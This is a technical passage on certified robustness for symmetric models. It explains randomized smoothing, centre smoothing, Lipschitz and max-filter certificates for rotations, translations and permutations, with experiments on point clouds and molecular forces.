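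Translations need more care because shifting a point cloud changes its norm. Schuchardt and Günnemann's general theorem states the short formula for translations too, but the integral in that formula diverges in this case. Their detailed proof for translations instead integrates the full Gaussian density and is sound.

### Computing the certificate

Applying the result to a particular group requires evaluating the group average, finding the threshold κ at which the worst classifier returns y with probability p around X, and computing how often that classifier returns y around X′. All three steps have exact formulas for translations.

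For rotations of the plane, only the average does. Let a be ⟨Z, X⟩ and let b be the same product after turning X by 90 degrees clockwise. Rotating Z by an angle θ turns the product ⟨RZ, X⟩ into a cos θ + b sin θ, which is a cosine wave of height √(a² + b²). Averaging its exponential over the full circle gives

I₀(√(a² + b²)/σ²),

where I₀ is a standard function, the modified Bessel function of order zero. It increases with its argument, so the average depends on how well Z matches X at the best angle.

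The remaining two steps use random sampling without running the network. The ratio depends on Z only through four numbers, the values of a and b for X and for X′, which follow a four-dimensional normal distribution however many points the cloud has. With 10,000 samples for each step, the computation took 0.05 seconds. In three dimensions, the ratio depends on sixteen numbers, and the average over rotations requires numerical integration over two angles. One certificate then took 6.3 seconds, while the ordinary certificate takes less than a millisecond once p is known.

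Because p, κ and the final probability are all estimated from samples, the procedure replaces each with a lower confidence bound. Schuchardt and Günnemann allow these bounds to fail with probabilities α, α/2 and α/3, where α = 0.001. The combined failure rate can therefore reach about 0.0018, rather than the 0.001 they state. This small discrepancy favours the tight certificate in their comparisons.

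The tight certificate for rotations also lacks a radius. It is evaluated for one X′ at a time, and the result depends on the perturbation's direction as well as its size. For the orbit-based certificate, the single number r defines the entire certified region.

### Translations leave no room for improvement, rotations do

For translations, the worst invariant classifier returns y around X′ with probability

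Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ − mean‖/σ).

This exceeds one half exactly when the centred perturbation is shorter than σ Φ⁻¹(p). The orbit-based test uses the same condition, so the simple certificate is already tight.

For a centred perturbation, the worst-case classifier without any invariance constraint has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the perturbation, so it decides by the inner product of the noisy point cloud and the displacements. Because the displacements sum to zero, shifting the whole cloud doesn't change this inner product. The classifier is therefore translation-invariant, so restricting the search to translation-invariant classifiers does not exclude it.

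No classifier with a flat decision boundary is rotation-invariant. In the plane, a half turn about the origin replaces every cloud Z by −Z, which moves some clouds from one side of the boundary to the other. In three dimensions, a half turn about a suitable axis does the same. Up to sets of probability zero, only a classifier with a flat boundary attains the ordinary worst case, so every rotation-invariant classifier does strictly better. Schuchardt and Günnemann use this to prove that the tight certificate gives a strictly higher probability than the orbit-based one whenever p lies strictly between 0 and 1 and X′ is not a rotated copy of X.

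The tight certificate can cover much larger perturbations than the orbit-based one. In one of the paper's examples, σ is 0.5, the clean cloud has norm ‖X‖ = 0.01, and the base model returns the top class with probability p = 0.8. The attacker enlarges the cloud without rotating it, so the orbit-based certificate gains nothing over the ordinary one. Both cover a perturbation of length about 0.4, while the tight certificate covers 0.73.

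These numbers can be derived in two dimensions, where one coordinate measures how strongly a noisy cloud resembles the clean shape and the other how strongly it resembles that shape turned by 90 degrees. Rotating the noisy cloud moves this point around the origin. Since the clean cloud is tiny, its noisy copies centre almost exactly on the origin. The ordinary worst-case classifier returns y on one side of a straight line 0.42 from the origin, and that side contains 80% of the noise. Shifting the noise by 0.42 towards the line leaves only half of it on that side. If the classifier is rotation-invariant, a line cannot bound the region where it returns y, and the worst case is a disc around the origin. The disc needs a radius of 0.90 to contain 80% of the noise, and the noise must shift by 0.73 before only half remains inside.

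The example is artificial, however, because the noise in each coordinate is fifty times as large as the norm of the cloud. Schuchardt and Günnemann also calculated the smallest p at which each certificate still works, for a grid of perturbation directions and several sizes. When ‖X‖ was a hundredth of σ and the perturbation no longer than σ, the tight certificate worked at a smaller p than the ordinary one in every direction. When ‖X‖ was ten times σ, it did so only for perturbations close to pure rotations, which the orbit-based certificate also handles.

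The likely reason the advantage disappears is geometric. The orbit of a cloud under rotation of the plane is a circle with radius ‖X‖. If σ is much smaller than this radius, the noise reaches only a short arc, which is nearly straight. Rotation invariance then acts almost like translation invariance, for which the orbit-based certificate is already the best possible.

### Experiments on point clouds

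Schuchardt and Günnemann then tested the certificates on two standard datasets. ModelNet40 contains computer-designed objects in 40 categories, such as chairs and aeroplanes, with 2,468 objects in the test set. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, 10,000 of them for testing, which they converted to two-dimensional point clouds by keeping the bright pixels. Every cloud had 1,024 points and fitted inside a ball of radius 1. The researchers merged the classes 6 and 9 because the models ignore rotation.

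The experiments used versions of two existing networks, PointNet and DGCNN, made invariant to rotation and translation. The procedure centres a point cloud, finds its principal axes (the directions in which it is most and least spread out), runs the network on each possible alignment of these with the coordinate axes, and averages the outputs. A third network used a learned attention layer to combine the aligned copies. All networks were trained on noisy data. Each certification bound used 10,000 samples with α = 0.001.

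The average norm of the test clouds was 10.67 for MNIST and 19.17 for ModelNet40. Accuracy stayed above 50% only at noise levels σ up to about 0.25. At those levels, the average norm was more than forty times σ, well into the range where the two gray-box certificates should agree.

In the main experiment, both σ and the perturbation length were 0.1. For each test cloud, Schuchardt and Günnemann drew ten random perturbations of that length and rotated each result by up to 10 degrees. They then counted how many of these inputs had a correct clean prediction and a proof that the perturbed prediction was the same.

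- For the ordinary certificate, the share fell close to zero at a rotation of 2 degrees.
- For the orbit-based certificate, it stayed almost constant as the angle grew.
- The tight certificate stayed almost constant too, but there was not one sample that it alone could certify.

The fall occurs because even a small rotation moves a cloud farther than the certified radius. Rotating a cloud of norm 10.67 by 2 degrees moves it 2 × 10.67 × sin(1°) = 0.37. If all 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p is 0.9993 and the certified radius is 3.2σ = 0.32, so even a perfectly consistent model cannot get an ordinary certificate that covers a 2-degree rotation of an average digit. The limit is about 1.7 degrees with no other perturbation. More samples would hardly help, since covering 2 degrees would take about 70,000 unanimous samples and covering 3 degrees about 600 million.

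The smoothed models are invariant to rotation, so rotating the input could not have changed their labels, and none of this means that the predictions were fragile. The orbit-based certificate removes the rotation and has to cover only the remaining perturbation of length 0.1. A lower bound on p above 0.84 is enough for that, whatever the angle of rotation.

The result was the same in further tests with angles up to 90 degrees, three noise levels, perturbations from half to twice σ, and all three networks on ModelNet40. The theorem proves that the exact tight certificate is slightly stronger, but the gain was too small to outweigh the sampling error in its estimates.

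Random perturbations might have missed the directions in which the tight certificate does best, so a separate test on MNIST enlarged the digits, as in the artificial example. The tight and orbit-based certificates again gave similar certified accuracies. With σ = 0.2, certificates based on rotation invariance alone stopped at a perturbation length of about 0.62, close to the limit of 3.2σ = 0.64 that 10,000 samples impose. When translation invariance was added, some predictions still had certificates at 0.8. The digits were not centred on the origin, so enlarging them also shifted them, and translation invariance allowed the certificate to discount the shift.

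For rotations and translations of ordinary point clouds, the orbit-based certificate therefore seems the sensible choice. It requires nothing beyond the ordinary certificate, and a user can describe the region it certifies. As with the 3DVerifier result, the certificates also cover every reordering of the points, but the reported figures do not include these reorderings.

### Groups without a tight certificate

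In 2022 Schuchardt and Günnemann gave tight certificates for translations in any dimension, and for rotations in two and three dimensions, with or without translations. They gave none for reflections or for permutations of the points, but thought their method might extend to both. They did not address the renumbering of graph nodes, the symmetries of flat images, or symmetries that involve time.

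Reflections look manageable because the group average would be the average over all rotations of the cloud plus the same average for its mirror image. The sampling procedure could stay the same.

Permutations are harder because the average has one term for every ordering of the points. This sum is the permanent of a matrix, which is like a determinant without the minus signs, and no known polynomial-time algorithm computes it exactly. A tight certificate could still be worth having, because reordering leaves a flat boundary unchanged only if the perturbation moves every point by the same vector. For all other perturbations there is room for improvement, by the same argument as for rotations.

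The improvement may be larger than it was for rotations. An MNIST image has only 784 pixels, so a cloud of 1,024 points made from one has at least 240 repeats. Noise scrambles points that coincide or lie close together, and the output of a classifier that ignores order does not depend on which point is which. This case is more like the tiny cloud in the artificial example than a large cloud being rotated, so the close agreement found for rotations may not hold here.

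Later work does not seem to have produced a tight certificate for permutations or reflections. Schuchardt and colleagues returned to permutations in 2023, but they used the orbit-based approach, measuring distance after the best matching.

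## How can smoothing certify a network without breaking its symmetry?

A certificate covers transformed copies of an input only if the smoothed model is equivariant. Smoothing an equivariant base model can break its symmetry, either through the noise it adds or through the way it combines the noisy outputs.

Suppose a rotation-equivariant network predicts an arrow in the plane, and on three noisy copies of an input it returns (0, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 10). The componentwise median, a common way to combine such outputs, takes the middle value of each coordinate separately and here gives (0, 0). If the input and its noisy copies are rotated by about 37 degrees (cosine 0.8, sine 0.6), the outputs rotate to (0, 0), (4, 3) and (−6, 8), and their componentwise median is (0, 3). Rotating the original median gives (0, 0), so the smoothed prediction is off by 3 even though the network itself rotated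 its outputs correctly. A certificate with an output tolerance of 1, computed at the original orientation, would not hold for the rotated input.

### Three parts that must each be equivariant

A smoothed model has three parts: the random noise, the base model h and a rule that combines the noisy outputs into one prediction. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that the smoothed model f is equivariant if all three parts are:

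- Noise: drawing noisy copies of gx gives the same distribution as drawing noisy copies of x and applying g to each.
- Base model: h(gz) = g h(z) for every input z.
- Combining rule: applying g to every output and then combining gives the same result as combining and then applying g.

To prove this, let Z be a random noisy copy of x. By the condition on the noise, gZ has the same distribution as a noisy copy of gx, so the outputs around gx have the distribution of h(gZ). Since the base model is equivariant, h(gZ) = g h(Z), so the outputs around gx are distributed like the outputs around x with g applied to each. By the condition on the combining rule, combining them gives g f(x), so f(gx) = g f(x). Any classic certificate for f therefore also proves equivariant-robustness.

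The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A base model that always returns the zero vector stays rotation-equivariant however one smooths it.

The condition on the base model is easy to overlook. *MLIP Arena* notes that some recent force models without built-in symmetry compete well with equivariant ones, but adding a little symmetric noise does not make them equivariant. Accuracy doesn't reveal missing symmetry. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* describes a toy potential with an orientation-dependent term that makes it more accurate than a rotation-symmetric variant. On the test cluster, the orientation-dependent potential's energy did not change under rotation, but its forces differed from the correctly rotated ones by 0.21 eV/Å on average.

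### Combining the outputs

For classification, the usual rule is a majority vote, taken separately for each label if there are several. Any rule that treats each component separately and in the same way is equivariant to permutations of the components, because reordering them before or after applying the rule gives the same result. Leaving the output unchanged is also a permutation, so a componentwise rule preserves invariance too. For an invariant task such as naming the object in a point cloud, only the noise and the base model therefore need checking.

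The mean preserves far more symmetries because averaging is linear, which makes it equivariant to every affine transformation (a linear map followed by a shift), including rotations. The mean of the three arrows is (1.67, 3.33) before the turn and (−0.67, 3.67) after it, which is the same arrow turned by 37 degrees. But the mean is difficult to certify because a rare, enormous output can move it arbitrarily far. The certificates that Schuchardt and colleagues consider for the mean therefore require known lower and upper bounds on every output, and forces have no natural bounds. Capping the length of each force vector would impose bounds without breaking rotation equivariance, but capping each coordinate would break it.

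The componentwise median needs no bounds because it ignores outliers. It keeps permutations and separate rescalings or shifts of each coordinate, but among rotations it keeps only those that swap axes and flip signs, such as quarter turns of the plane. Its certificate gives a range for each coordinate, so the perturbed prediction lies in a box. To prove that the prediction changes by at most δ, the box must fit inside the ball of radius δ around the clean prediction. (The 2023 paper has this the wrong way round, with the ball inside the box, which would not bound the change.)

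Axis-aligned boxes remain popular. To handle models with several distinct likely answers, *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) divides the output space into parts and states its guarantee for unions of such boxes. A general rotation tilts a box out of alignment with the axes, so the regions certified for one orientation do not carry over to another without further argument.

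*TrajRS* (2026) certifies predictions of where pedestrians will walk. It checks whether each noisy prediction lies within a distance s of the true path and takes a majority vote, rather than combining the predicted paths. If the distance stays the same when both paths rotate, each yes-or-no answer is invariant, and the vote keeps the symmetry for an equivariant predictor under isotropic noise. The certificate requires the true path, so people can use it to evaluate a model on test data but not to check a prediction in use.

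### Choosing the noise

Noise that acts on each component independently and in the same way is equivariant to permutations. Examples are Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise, as well as sparsity-aware noise, which randomly adds and deletes the edges of a graph. A quarter turn of a square image only permutes its pixels, so pixelwise noise of this kind is also equivariant to quarter turns.

Rotations of a point cloud restrict the choice of noise further. Uniform noise fills a cube around each point, and a cube turned by 45 degrees covers a different region, so this noise does not preserve rotational symmetry. The density of isotropic Gaussian noise depends only on the distance from the clean input, so smoothing with it preserves a network's symmetry under every transformation that preserves distances. It is the only noise with independent coordinates that is unchanged by every rotation.

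Anisotropic noise, whose strength differs between coordinates, can break equivariance to rotations or to reorderings. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) develops certificates for such noise. In a point cloud, stronger noise along the vertical axis breaks equivariance to rotations but not to reorderings of the points, while stronger noise on the first hundred points does the reverse. An anisotropic certificate may cover a larger region around one input, but without equivariance it does not carry over to transformed copies of that input.

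Noise can also depend on the data. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) finds an input's nearest neighbours in a data set, computes the directions in which they vary most, and adds noise only along those directions. Rotating the input generally changes which examples are its nearest neighbours, so the noise is equivariant only if the data set also contains rotated copies of the original neighbours.

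Certificates against particular deformations, such as small rotations or changes of size, use random transformations as noise. This noise is equivariant if every random transformation commutes with the group. Scaling about the origin commutes with rotation about the origin, so random scaling keeps rotation equivariance. It does not keep translation equivariance, since doubling a point cloud's size and then shifting it by 1 gives a different result from shifting it first. Commuting is sufficient but not necessary. Adding a fixed noise vector does not commute with rotation, but Gaussian noise is still equivariant because rotation leaves its distribution unchanged.

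Some systems also discard noisy samples before the vote, for example those on which the network is unsure. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the ordinary radius is then wrong if computed from the surviving votes. In one example, the input is a single number, σ is 1, and the filter discards all samples between −1 and 1. Samples below −1 get label 0 and samples above 1 get label 1. At the input −0.1, label 0 receives 57.6% of the surviving votes, for which the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the winning label changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Counting discarded samples in the total corrects the error, because the formula then uses the probability that a sample survives and gets a given label. In this example, the corrected radius is exactly 0.1.

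The votes that remain after filtering give a valid radius if the set of retained inputs is convex. To keep a symmetry, the filter must also treat all transformed copies of an input alike. Retaining only point clouds whose norm is below a limit meets both requirements for rotations, because these clouds form a ball, which is convex and unchanged by rotation. Retaining only inputs that a rotation-invariant network classifies confidently also keeps the symmetry, but that set is rarely convex, so the radius must be computed with the corrected formula.

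### Centre smoothing

A smoothing rule for molecular forces has to rotate with the outputs and tolerate outliers. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) introduced such a rule for almost any kind of output, provided we can measure the distance between two outputs. The smoothed prediction f(x) is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs.

The certificate relies on an overlap between two balls in output space. Suppose that, for every input x′ within the budget ε of x, the ball of radius R around f(x) contains more than half of the noisy outputs at x′. The smallest ball containing at least half of those outputs is centred at f(x′), and its radius is at most R because the ball around f(x) already contains enough of them. One ball contains more than half of the outputs and the other at least half, so they share an output y. Since y is within R of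 both f(x) and f(x′), the triangle inequality implies that f(x) and f(x′) are at most 2R apart.

It remains to find R without examining every x′. Whether an output falls inside the ball is a yes-or-no question, so the Gaussian bound for classifiers limits how far the ball's share of the outputs can fall between x and x′. The procedure makes the ball large enough for this share to stay above one half, with a small margin Δ for sampling error:

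1. Draw n noisy copies of x and run the base model on each. Choose the output z whose median distance to all the outputs is smallest.
2. Draw n fresh copies and check that the ball found in step 1 still contains nearly half of the outputs. If it does not, abstain.
3. Draw m more copies and list the distances of their outputs from z. Compute q = Φ(Φ⁻¹(½ + Δ) + ε/σ) + √(ln(1/α₂)/(2m)), where α₂ is the permitted failure probability of this step. Let R be the distance within which a share q of the outputs lie.
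4. Certify that the prediction changes by at most δ = 3R.

The factor is 3 rather than 2 because step 1 only approximates the best centre. Finding the exact smallest ball is NP-complete for general distances. But any two outputs inside a ball of radius r are at most 2r apart, so a ball centred on one of them needs at most twice the optimal radius.

With Δ = 0.05, m = 10,000 and α₂ = 0.005, q is 0.886 for an input budget of σ, so R must cover 88.6% of the sampled distances. At a budget of 2σ, q is 0.9995, so R is nearly the largest sampled distance. Just above that budget, q exceeds 1 and the method fails. A million samples would raise the limit only to about 2.8σ. At a budget of zero, q is still 0.566, so δ always includes the spread caused by the smoothing noise and does not shrink to zero with the perturbation.

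Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on a face detector. They measured the distance between two bounding boxes as one minus their overlap, which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. With budgets up to 0.5 and noise half as large as the budget, the median certificate guaranteed an overlap of at least 80%. In their experiments, smoothing and certifying an input took one to three minutes on one graphics card.

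Schuchardt and colleagues prove that centre smoothing is equivariant to every group that acts isometrically on the outputs. An isometry maps each ball to a ball of the same radius, so the smallest ball around a set of outputs becomes the smallest ball around the transformed outputs. In the opening example, the smallest ball containing two of the three arrows has its centre at (2.5, 0). After the turn, the centre is (2, 1.5), which is the old centre turned by 37 degrees. The sampled version chooses its centre using only pairwise distances, which rotation does not change.

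The proof assumes that there is only one smallest ball. Suppose the outputs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with probability one half each. A half turn swaps them and leaves the distribution unchanged, so an equivariant rule would have to return (0, 0), the only vector that a half turn does not change. Centre smoothing instead returns one of the two outputs, so it is not exactly equivariant. The certificate still holds, because the overlap argument bounds the distance from f(x) to the centre of every smallest ball at x′, and undoing the rotation on f(gx′) gives one of these centres. Random sampling does not invalidate the certificate either, because a run on gx′ has the same distribution as a run on x′ once the rotation is undone.

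### Certified point clouds

In their 2023 experiments, Schuchardt and colleagues first classified the objects in ModelNet40 with PointNet and DGCNN, using Gaussian noise and a majority vote. These networks were invariant to the order of the points but, unlike the versions in the 2022 experiments, not to rotation. The certificates therefore cover reordered copies of the perturbed clouds but not rotated ones. Each certificate used 1,000 samples to choose the label and 10,000 to certify it, with α = 0.001.

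| Noise σ | PointNet accuracy | DGCNN accuracy | Largest certifiable distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.16 |
| 0.20 | above 80% | above 80% | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 75.5% | 79.9% | 0.80 |

The accuracies are certified at a budget of zero, where a certificate covers only the clean cloud and its reorderings. The last column shows the limit that 10,000 samples impose, which is 3.2σ. This limit applies only where nearly every sample gets the same label. At σ = 0.2, DGCNN kept clearly more certified accuracy than PointNet as the budget grew, and at σ = 0.25 its lead reached 6.3 percentage points. The two were almost identical at σ = 0.05.

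A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.64, spread evenly over a cloud's 1,024 points, moves each point by 0.02, or a fiftieth of the cloud's radius. The noise at σ = 0.2 typically moves each point by 0.35, so the network must recognise a chair under much more distortion than the method certifies in this case. If the attacker moves only one point, the same certificate covers a displacement of almost two thirds of the radius.

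Certifying the whole test set for 50 budgets took 82 minutes for PointNet on an older graphics card (about 2 seconds per cloud) and 10 hours for DGCNN on a much faster one (about 15 seconds per cloud). 3DVerifier's average certified distance is larger than any in the table, but it cannot handle DGCNN, whereas smoothing works with any network.

### Certified molecular forces

The second experiment tested a continuous symmetry. DimeNet++ predicts the forces on a molecule's atoms by differentiating a predicted energy, and these forces rotate with the molecule by construction. Schuchardt and colleagues trained a separate model on 1,000 configurations of each of the eight molecules in MD17, a dataset of molecular simulations. They then applied centre smoothing with Gaussian noise of 1 femtometre (10⁻¹⁵ metres). By the chain argument, the certificates hold for every rotation, translation and reordering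 of the perturbed atoms, with 99% probability.

The average test errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.74 kcal/mol/Å. For total perturbations of up to 2 femtometres, the average certified change in the forces was 2 to 13 times smaller than the test error, and the model never abstained. Each configuration required 30,000 model runs, with 10,000 each for choosing the prediction, testing for abstention and certifying. Processing 1,000 configurations took 10.5 hours, or 38 seconds each.

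These perturbations are physically tiny. Two femtometres are 0.00002 Å, about the diameter of a proton, while a typical bond is 1 to 1.5 Å long and atoms at room temperature vibrate by a few hundredths of an ångström. The budget also applies to the whole molecule rather than to each atom. Schuchardt and colleagues present the certificates mainly as protection against measurement errors and errors from earlier simulation steps, rather than against attackers. The budget covers the rounding of coordinates to 32-bit numbers, which shifts a coordinate of 5 Å by at most 0.024 femtometres, but it is too small to cover measurement errors. Even good crystal structures leave positions uncertain by 0.001 Å (100 femtometres) or more.

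Comparing the certificates with the test error also makes them look tighter than they are. A carbon–hydrogen bond has a stiffness of roughly 700 kcal/mol/Å², so stretching it by 2 femtometres changes the force on each of its two atoms by 0.014 kcal/mol/Å. Averaged over the nine atoms of ethanol, the change is 0.003 kcal/mol/Å. For SchNet, another equivariant force model, the average certified change on ethanol was 0.04 kcal/mol/Å, more than ten times as much.

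More noise does not solve this. Raising σ to 10 and 100 femtometres increased both the largest certifiable perturbation and the certified change roughly in proportion to σ. At a σ of 1 femtometre, the smallest certified change is at least 0.015 kcal/mol/Å, a thirteenth of the smallest test error. A hundredfold increase in σ brings it to about 1.5 kcal/mol/Å, twice the largest test error, for perturbations of only 0.002 Å.

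The results also depended heavily on the network. SphereNet, a third equivariant model, had lower test errors than SchNet (0.45 to 1.4 kcal/mol/Å, compared with 0.51 to 1.89), but its certified changes were more than ten times as large, between 0.35 and 1.61. On malonaldehyde, the certificate allowed a larger change than SphereNet's average error on any molecule. Equivariance extends a certificate to all orientations without making the network's output change slowly within any one of them.

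### Certifying a mean without bounding the outputs

Since the mean keeps rotations, a certificate for it that does not need bounded outputs would be an alternative to centre smoothing. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, from July 2026, provides one for models that predict a single number. It uses the variance C of the base model's outputs under noise. Moving the input by a distance r reweights the noisy samples, and the mean shifts by the average of (output − mean) × (weight − 1). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this to √C times the standard deviation of the weights, which is √(exp(r²/σ²) − 1) for Gaussian noise. Setting the limit equal to δ gives the certified radius

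r = σ √(ln(1 + δ²/C)).

The paper considers only single-number outputs, but the bound extends to vectors if C is the largest variance in any direction, because we can apply the bound along the direction in which the mean shifts. Rotating the outputs does not change this largest variance, so this version would suit forces.

The radius is larger if we also estimate the gradient of the smoothed model. With σ = 0.75, a tolerance of 10 degrees and outputs with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the formula gives a radius of 0.62. If the gradient is zero, so that small shifts have no effect to first order, the radius rises to 0.80.

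The main test used the equivariant network that predicts a digit's rotation angle. On 100 images with a tolerance of 10 degrees, the version using the mean, variance, gradient and known output range reached an average radius of 0.210. Without the gradient, the average fell to 0.090. An earlier method called α-smoothing, which trims extreme outputs, averaged 0.120. At a radius of 0.15, the version with the gradient had a certified accuracy of 95%, compared with 39% for α-smoothing. A distance of 0.210 spread evenly over the image's 784 pixels changes each pixel by about two grey levels out of 255.

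These guarantees are weaker than those for classifiers, because the confidence bounds for the variance and gradient become exact only as the number of samples grows. In a check on 100 images, an attack broke the tolerance in two cases with perturbations smaller than the certified radius, once at 0.39 times that radius. The paper attributes both failures to sampling error within the expected failure rate.

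The experiment also doesn't certify all orientations, even though the network is equivariant by design. Adding noise to the image preserves the quarter-turn symmetry exactly, but averaging the output angles breaks it. If the noisy outputs are 170 and −170 degrees, their mean is 0, the opposite of the correct direction. After a quarter turn, the outputs are −100 and −80, with a mean of −90, and undoing the turn gives the correct answer of 180. Centre smoothing would respect the symmetry if distances were measured around the circle. Averaging unit vectors instead of angles and taking the direction of the result would also respect it, provided the average is not zero.

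## Can the certificate come from the network's Lipschitz constant?

Randomized smoothing runs a network thousands of times per input, but a known Lipschitz constant L gives a deterministic certificate after a single run. Let f(x) be the network's list of scores, one per class, so that the classifier returns the class with the highest score. The margin m is the gap between the top two scores. Before the label can change, another class has to catch up, so the difference between two scores must shrink by at least m. If the list of scores moves by a distance s, the difference between any two of them changes by at most √2 s, which happens when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. A perturbation of length r moves the scores by at most Lr, so the label is safe as long as √2 Lr is less than m. The certified radius is therefore

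m / (√2 L),

as in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024). With scores of 2.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and L = 1, the margin is 1.4 and the radius is 0.99.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of Lipschitz-based certificates, notes that every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a Lipschitz constant. However, it is hard to know the constant and keep it small compared with the margins. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound, but for an ordinary network it is usually far too large to be useful, so researchers design layers whose constants are at most 1.

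### The same constant in orbit distance

Suppose f is also invariant under a group G. Then for every g in G,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ = ‖f(x) − f(gx′)‖ ≤ L d_in(x, gx′).

The left-hand side does not depend on g, so we can choose the g that makes the right-hand side smallest, which gives ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L d̂(x, x′). Since d̂ never exceeds d_in, any constant that works for d̂ also works for d_in. The best constant is therefore the same for both distances. Cahill, Iverson and Mixon (2023) prove this in *Towards a bilipschitz invariant theory* for every isometric action, including those with no best alignment. So an invariant network's margin radius is already a radius in orbit distance.

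For an equivariant network with Lipschitz constant L, undoing the group element in the output leaves the difference f(x) − f(x′), so an input budget of ε guarantees an output tolerance of δ = Lε. This tolerance shrinks to zero as the perturbation does, unlike the tolerance from centre smoothing.

Sorting is the simplest way to build an invariant network with a known constant. The lists (3, 1, 2) and (1.1, 2, 3.2) are 2.46 apart. Sorted in decreasing order, they become (3, 2, 1) and (3.2, 2, 1.1), which are 0.22 apart. No other reordering brings the lists closer, so 0.22 is their orbit distance under permutation. If we sort the input and then apply a network with L = 1, a margin of 0.5 at the first list gives a radius of 0.35, which includes the second list.

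Sorting is a canonical form, a rule that replaces each input with one fixed member of its orbit. It preserves orbit distances exactly because swapping two entries of a list is a reflection, and every finite group generated by reflections has a canonical form with this property. Tsoukanis (2026) uses this fact in *Distortion of Random Max Filters over Reflection Groups*. For sign changes, the canonical form takes the absolute value of each entry. Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026), in *When and How to Canonize*, show that centring a point cloud preserves orbit distances exactly for translations, and that a canonical form does so if and only if its Lipschitz constant is 1.

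### Max filters

Many groups are not generated by reflections, and a point in a cloud has several coordinates, so there is no single number to sort by. Cahill, Iverson and colleagues (2022), in *Group-invariant max filtering*, introduced invariants that work for any group of linear isometries. Choose a fixed vector z, called a template, with as many entries as the input. The max filter is

max over g in G of ⟨gz, x⟩,

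which measures how well the template matches the input at their best alignment. Its Lipschitz constant is the length of z. Convolutional networks contain a familiar case: sliding a pattern over an image and keeping only the strongest response is a max filter for translations.

One filter cannot give every orbit a different output, but for inputs with d entries, almost any choice of 2d templates does. Cahill and colleagues proved this for finite groups, and *Injectivity, stability, and positive definiteness of max filtering* (Mixon and Qaddura, 2022) extended it to every group of linear isometries with closed orbits.

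When the group reorders three numbers, the templates (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) give the largest entry, the sum of the two largest and the sum of all three. For (3, 1, 2), the outputs are 3, 5 and 6, and subtracting neighbouring outputs recovers the sorted list 3, 2, 1. For (1.1, 2, 3.2), the outputs are 3.2, 5.2 and 6.3. The two lists of outputs are 0.41 apart, nearly twice the orbit distance.

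An invariant map Φ is bilipschitz if there are positive constants α and β such that

α d̂(x, x′) ≤ ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ β d̂(x, x′) for all x and x′.

The upper bound gives robustness because applying a network with Lipschitz constant L to Φ(x) gives a function of x with constant at most βL. The lower bound keeps different objects distinguishable. The upper bound alone doesn't ensure this, since a map that sends every input to zero also satisfies it.

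The ratio β/α, called the distortion, limits how much the map Φ can shrink the certified radius. Suppose the inputs of two classes are always at least D apart in orbit distance. No classifier that labels them all correctly can guarantee a radius above D/2 for the closest pairs. After applying Φ, the classes are at least αD apart, so assigning each input to the nearer class keeps the label fixed within αD/2 in the output space. The label is therefore fixed within αD/(2β) in orbit distance, which is D/2 divided by the distortion. For the three templates above, α is 0.55 and β is 2.25, so the distortion is about 4 and the certified radius is at least about a quarter of D/2.

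### How much distortion is unavoidable

For some symmetries, mathematicians know the lowest distortion that any map into Euclidean space (or its infinite-dimensional version) can have. Blum-Smith, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Euclidean distortion of an orbit space*, collected the known values and added several. In the table, the point clouds have at least two dimensions and at least as many points as dimensions.

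| Data and symmetry | Lowest possible distortion |
|---|---|
| List of numbers, reordered | 1 |
| Vector x, not distinguished from −x | 1.41 |
| Ordered point cloud, rotated or reflected | 1.41 |
| Ordered point cloud, rotated only | between 1.41 and 2.83 |
| Point cloud in three or more dimensions, reordered | grows without limit with the number of points |
| Weighted graph, renumbered | grows without limit with the number of nodes |

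For reordered clouds in the plane, nobody knows whether the distortion stays bounded.

A certificate needs only the upper Lipschitz bound, so it is possible even when distortion is unlimited. PointNet applies the same small network to every point and keeps the largest value of each feature. If the small network has Lipschitz constant L, so does the pooled result, because a maximum over points changes by at most the largest change at any one point. With Lipschitz-bounded layers, such a network would have an orbit-distance certificate for reordering. Without a lower bound, however, clouds that are far apart may receive almost the same features.

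Random max filters have higher distortion than the best possible maps, but lower than early bounds suggested. For a finite group, Mixon and Qaddura proved a bound that grows roughly as the number of group elements to the power 2.5. Reorderings of ten numbers form a group of 10! elements, and (10!)^2.5 is about 2.5 × 10¹⁶. Tsoukanis showed in November 2026 that, as the number of random templates grows, the distortion for reorderings of d numbers approaches a limit of order d^1.5. For ten numbers, this limit is at most 29. For sign changes, the limit grows only as the square root of d and is 4.3 for ten numbers.

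Adding a linear map after the max filters can remove most of the remaining gap. When x and −x count as the same, no set of max filters alone has a distortion below 1.66. *Approximation theorems in bilipschitz invariant theory* proves that adding a linear map can bring the distortion as close as desired to the optimal 1.41. The same holds for finite groups of plane rotations. For reflection groups, a linear map reaches the optimum exactly, as in the earlier example where subtracting neighbouring outputs recovered the sorted list.

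*Tropical Invariants for Permutation Group Actions* (2025) constructs a bilipschitz map for any group that permutes the entries of a list. The map uses no random templates, but its output can be very large, with 362,890 entries for the cyclic shifts of ten numbers. Tsoukanis also proves that, for finite groups, an invariant ReLU network without bias terms is bilipschitz if it separates all orbits. The proof does not estimate the constants, so it does not by itself give a useful radius.

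### Kinks at symmetric inputs

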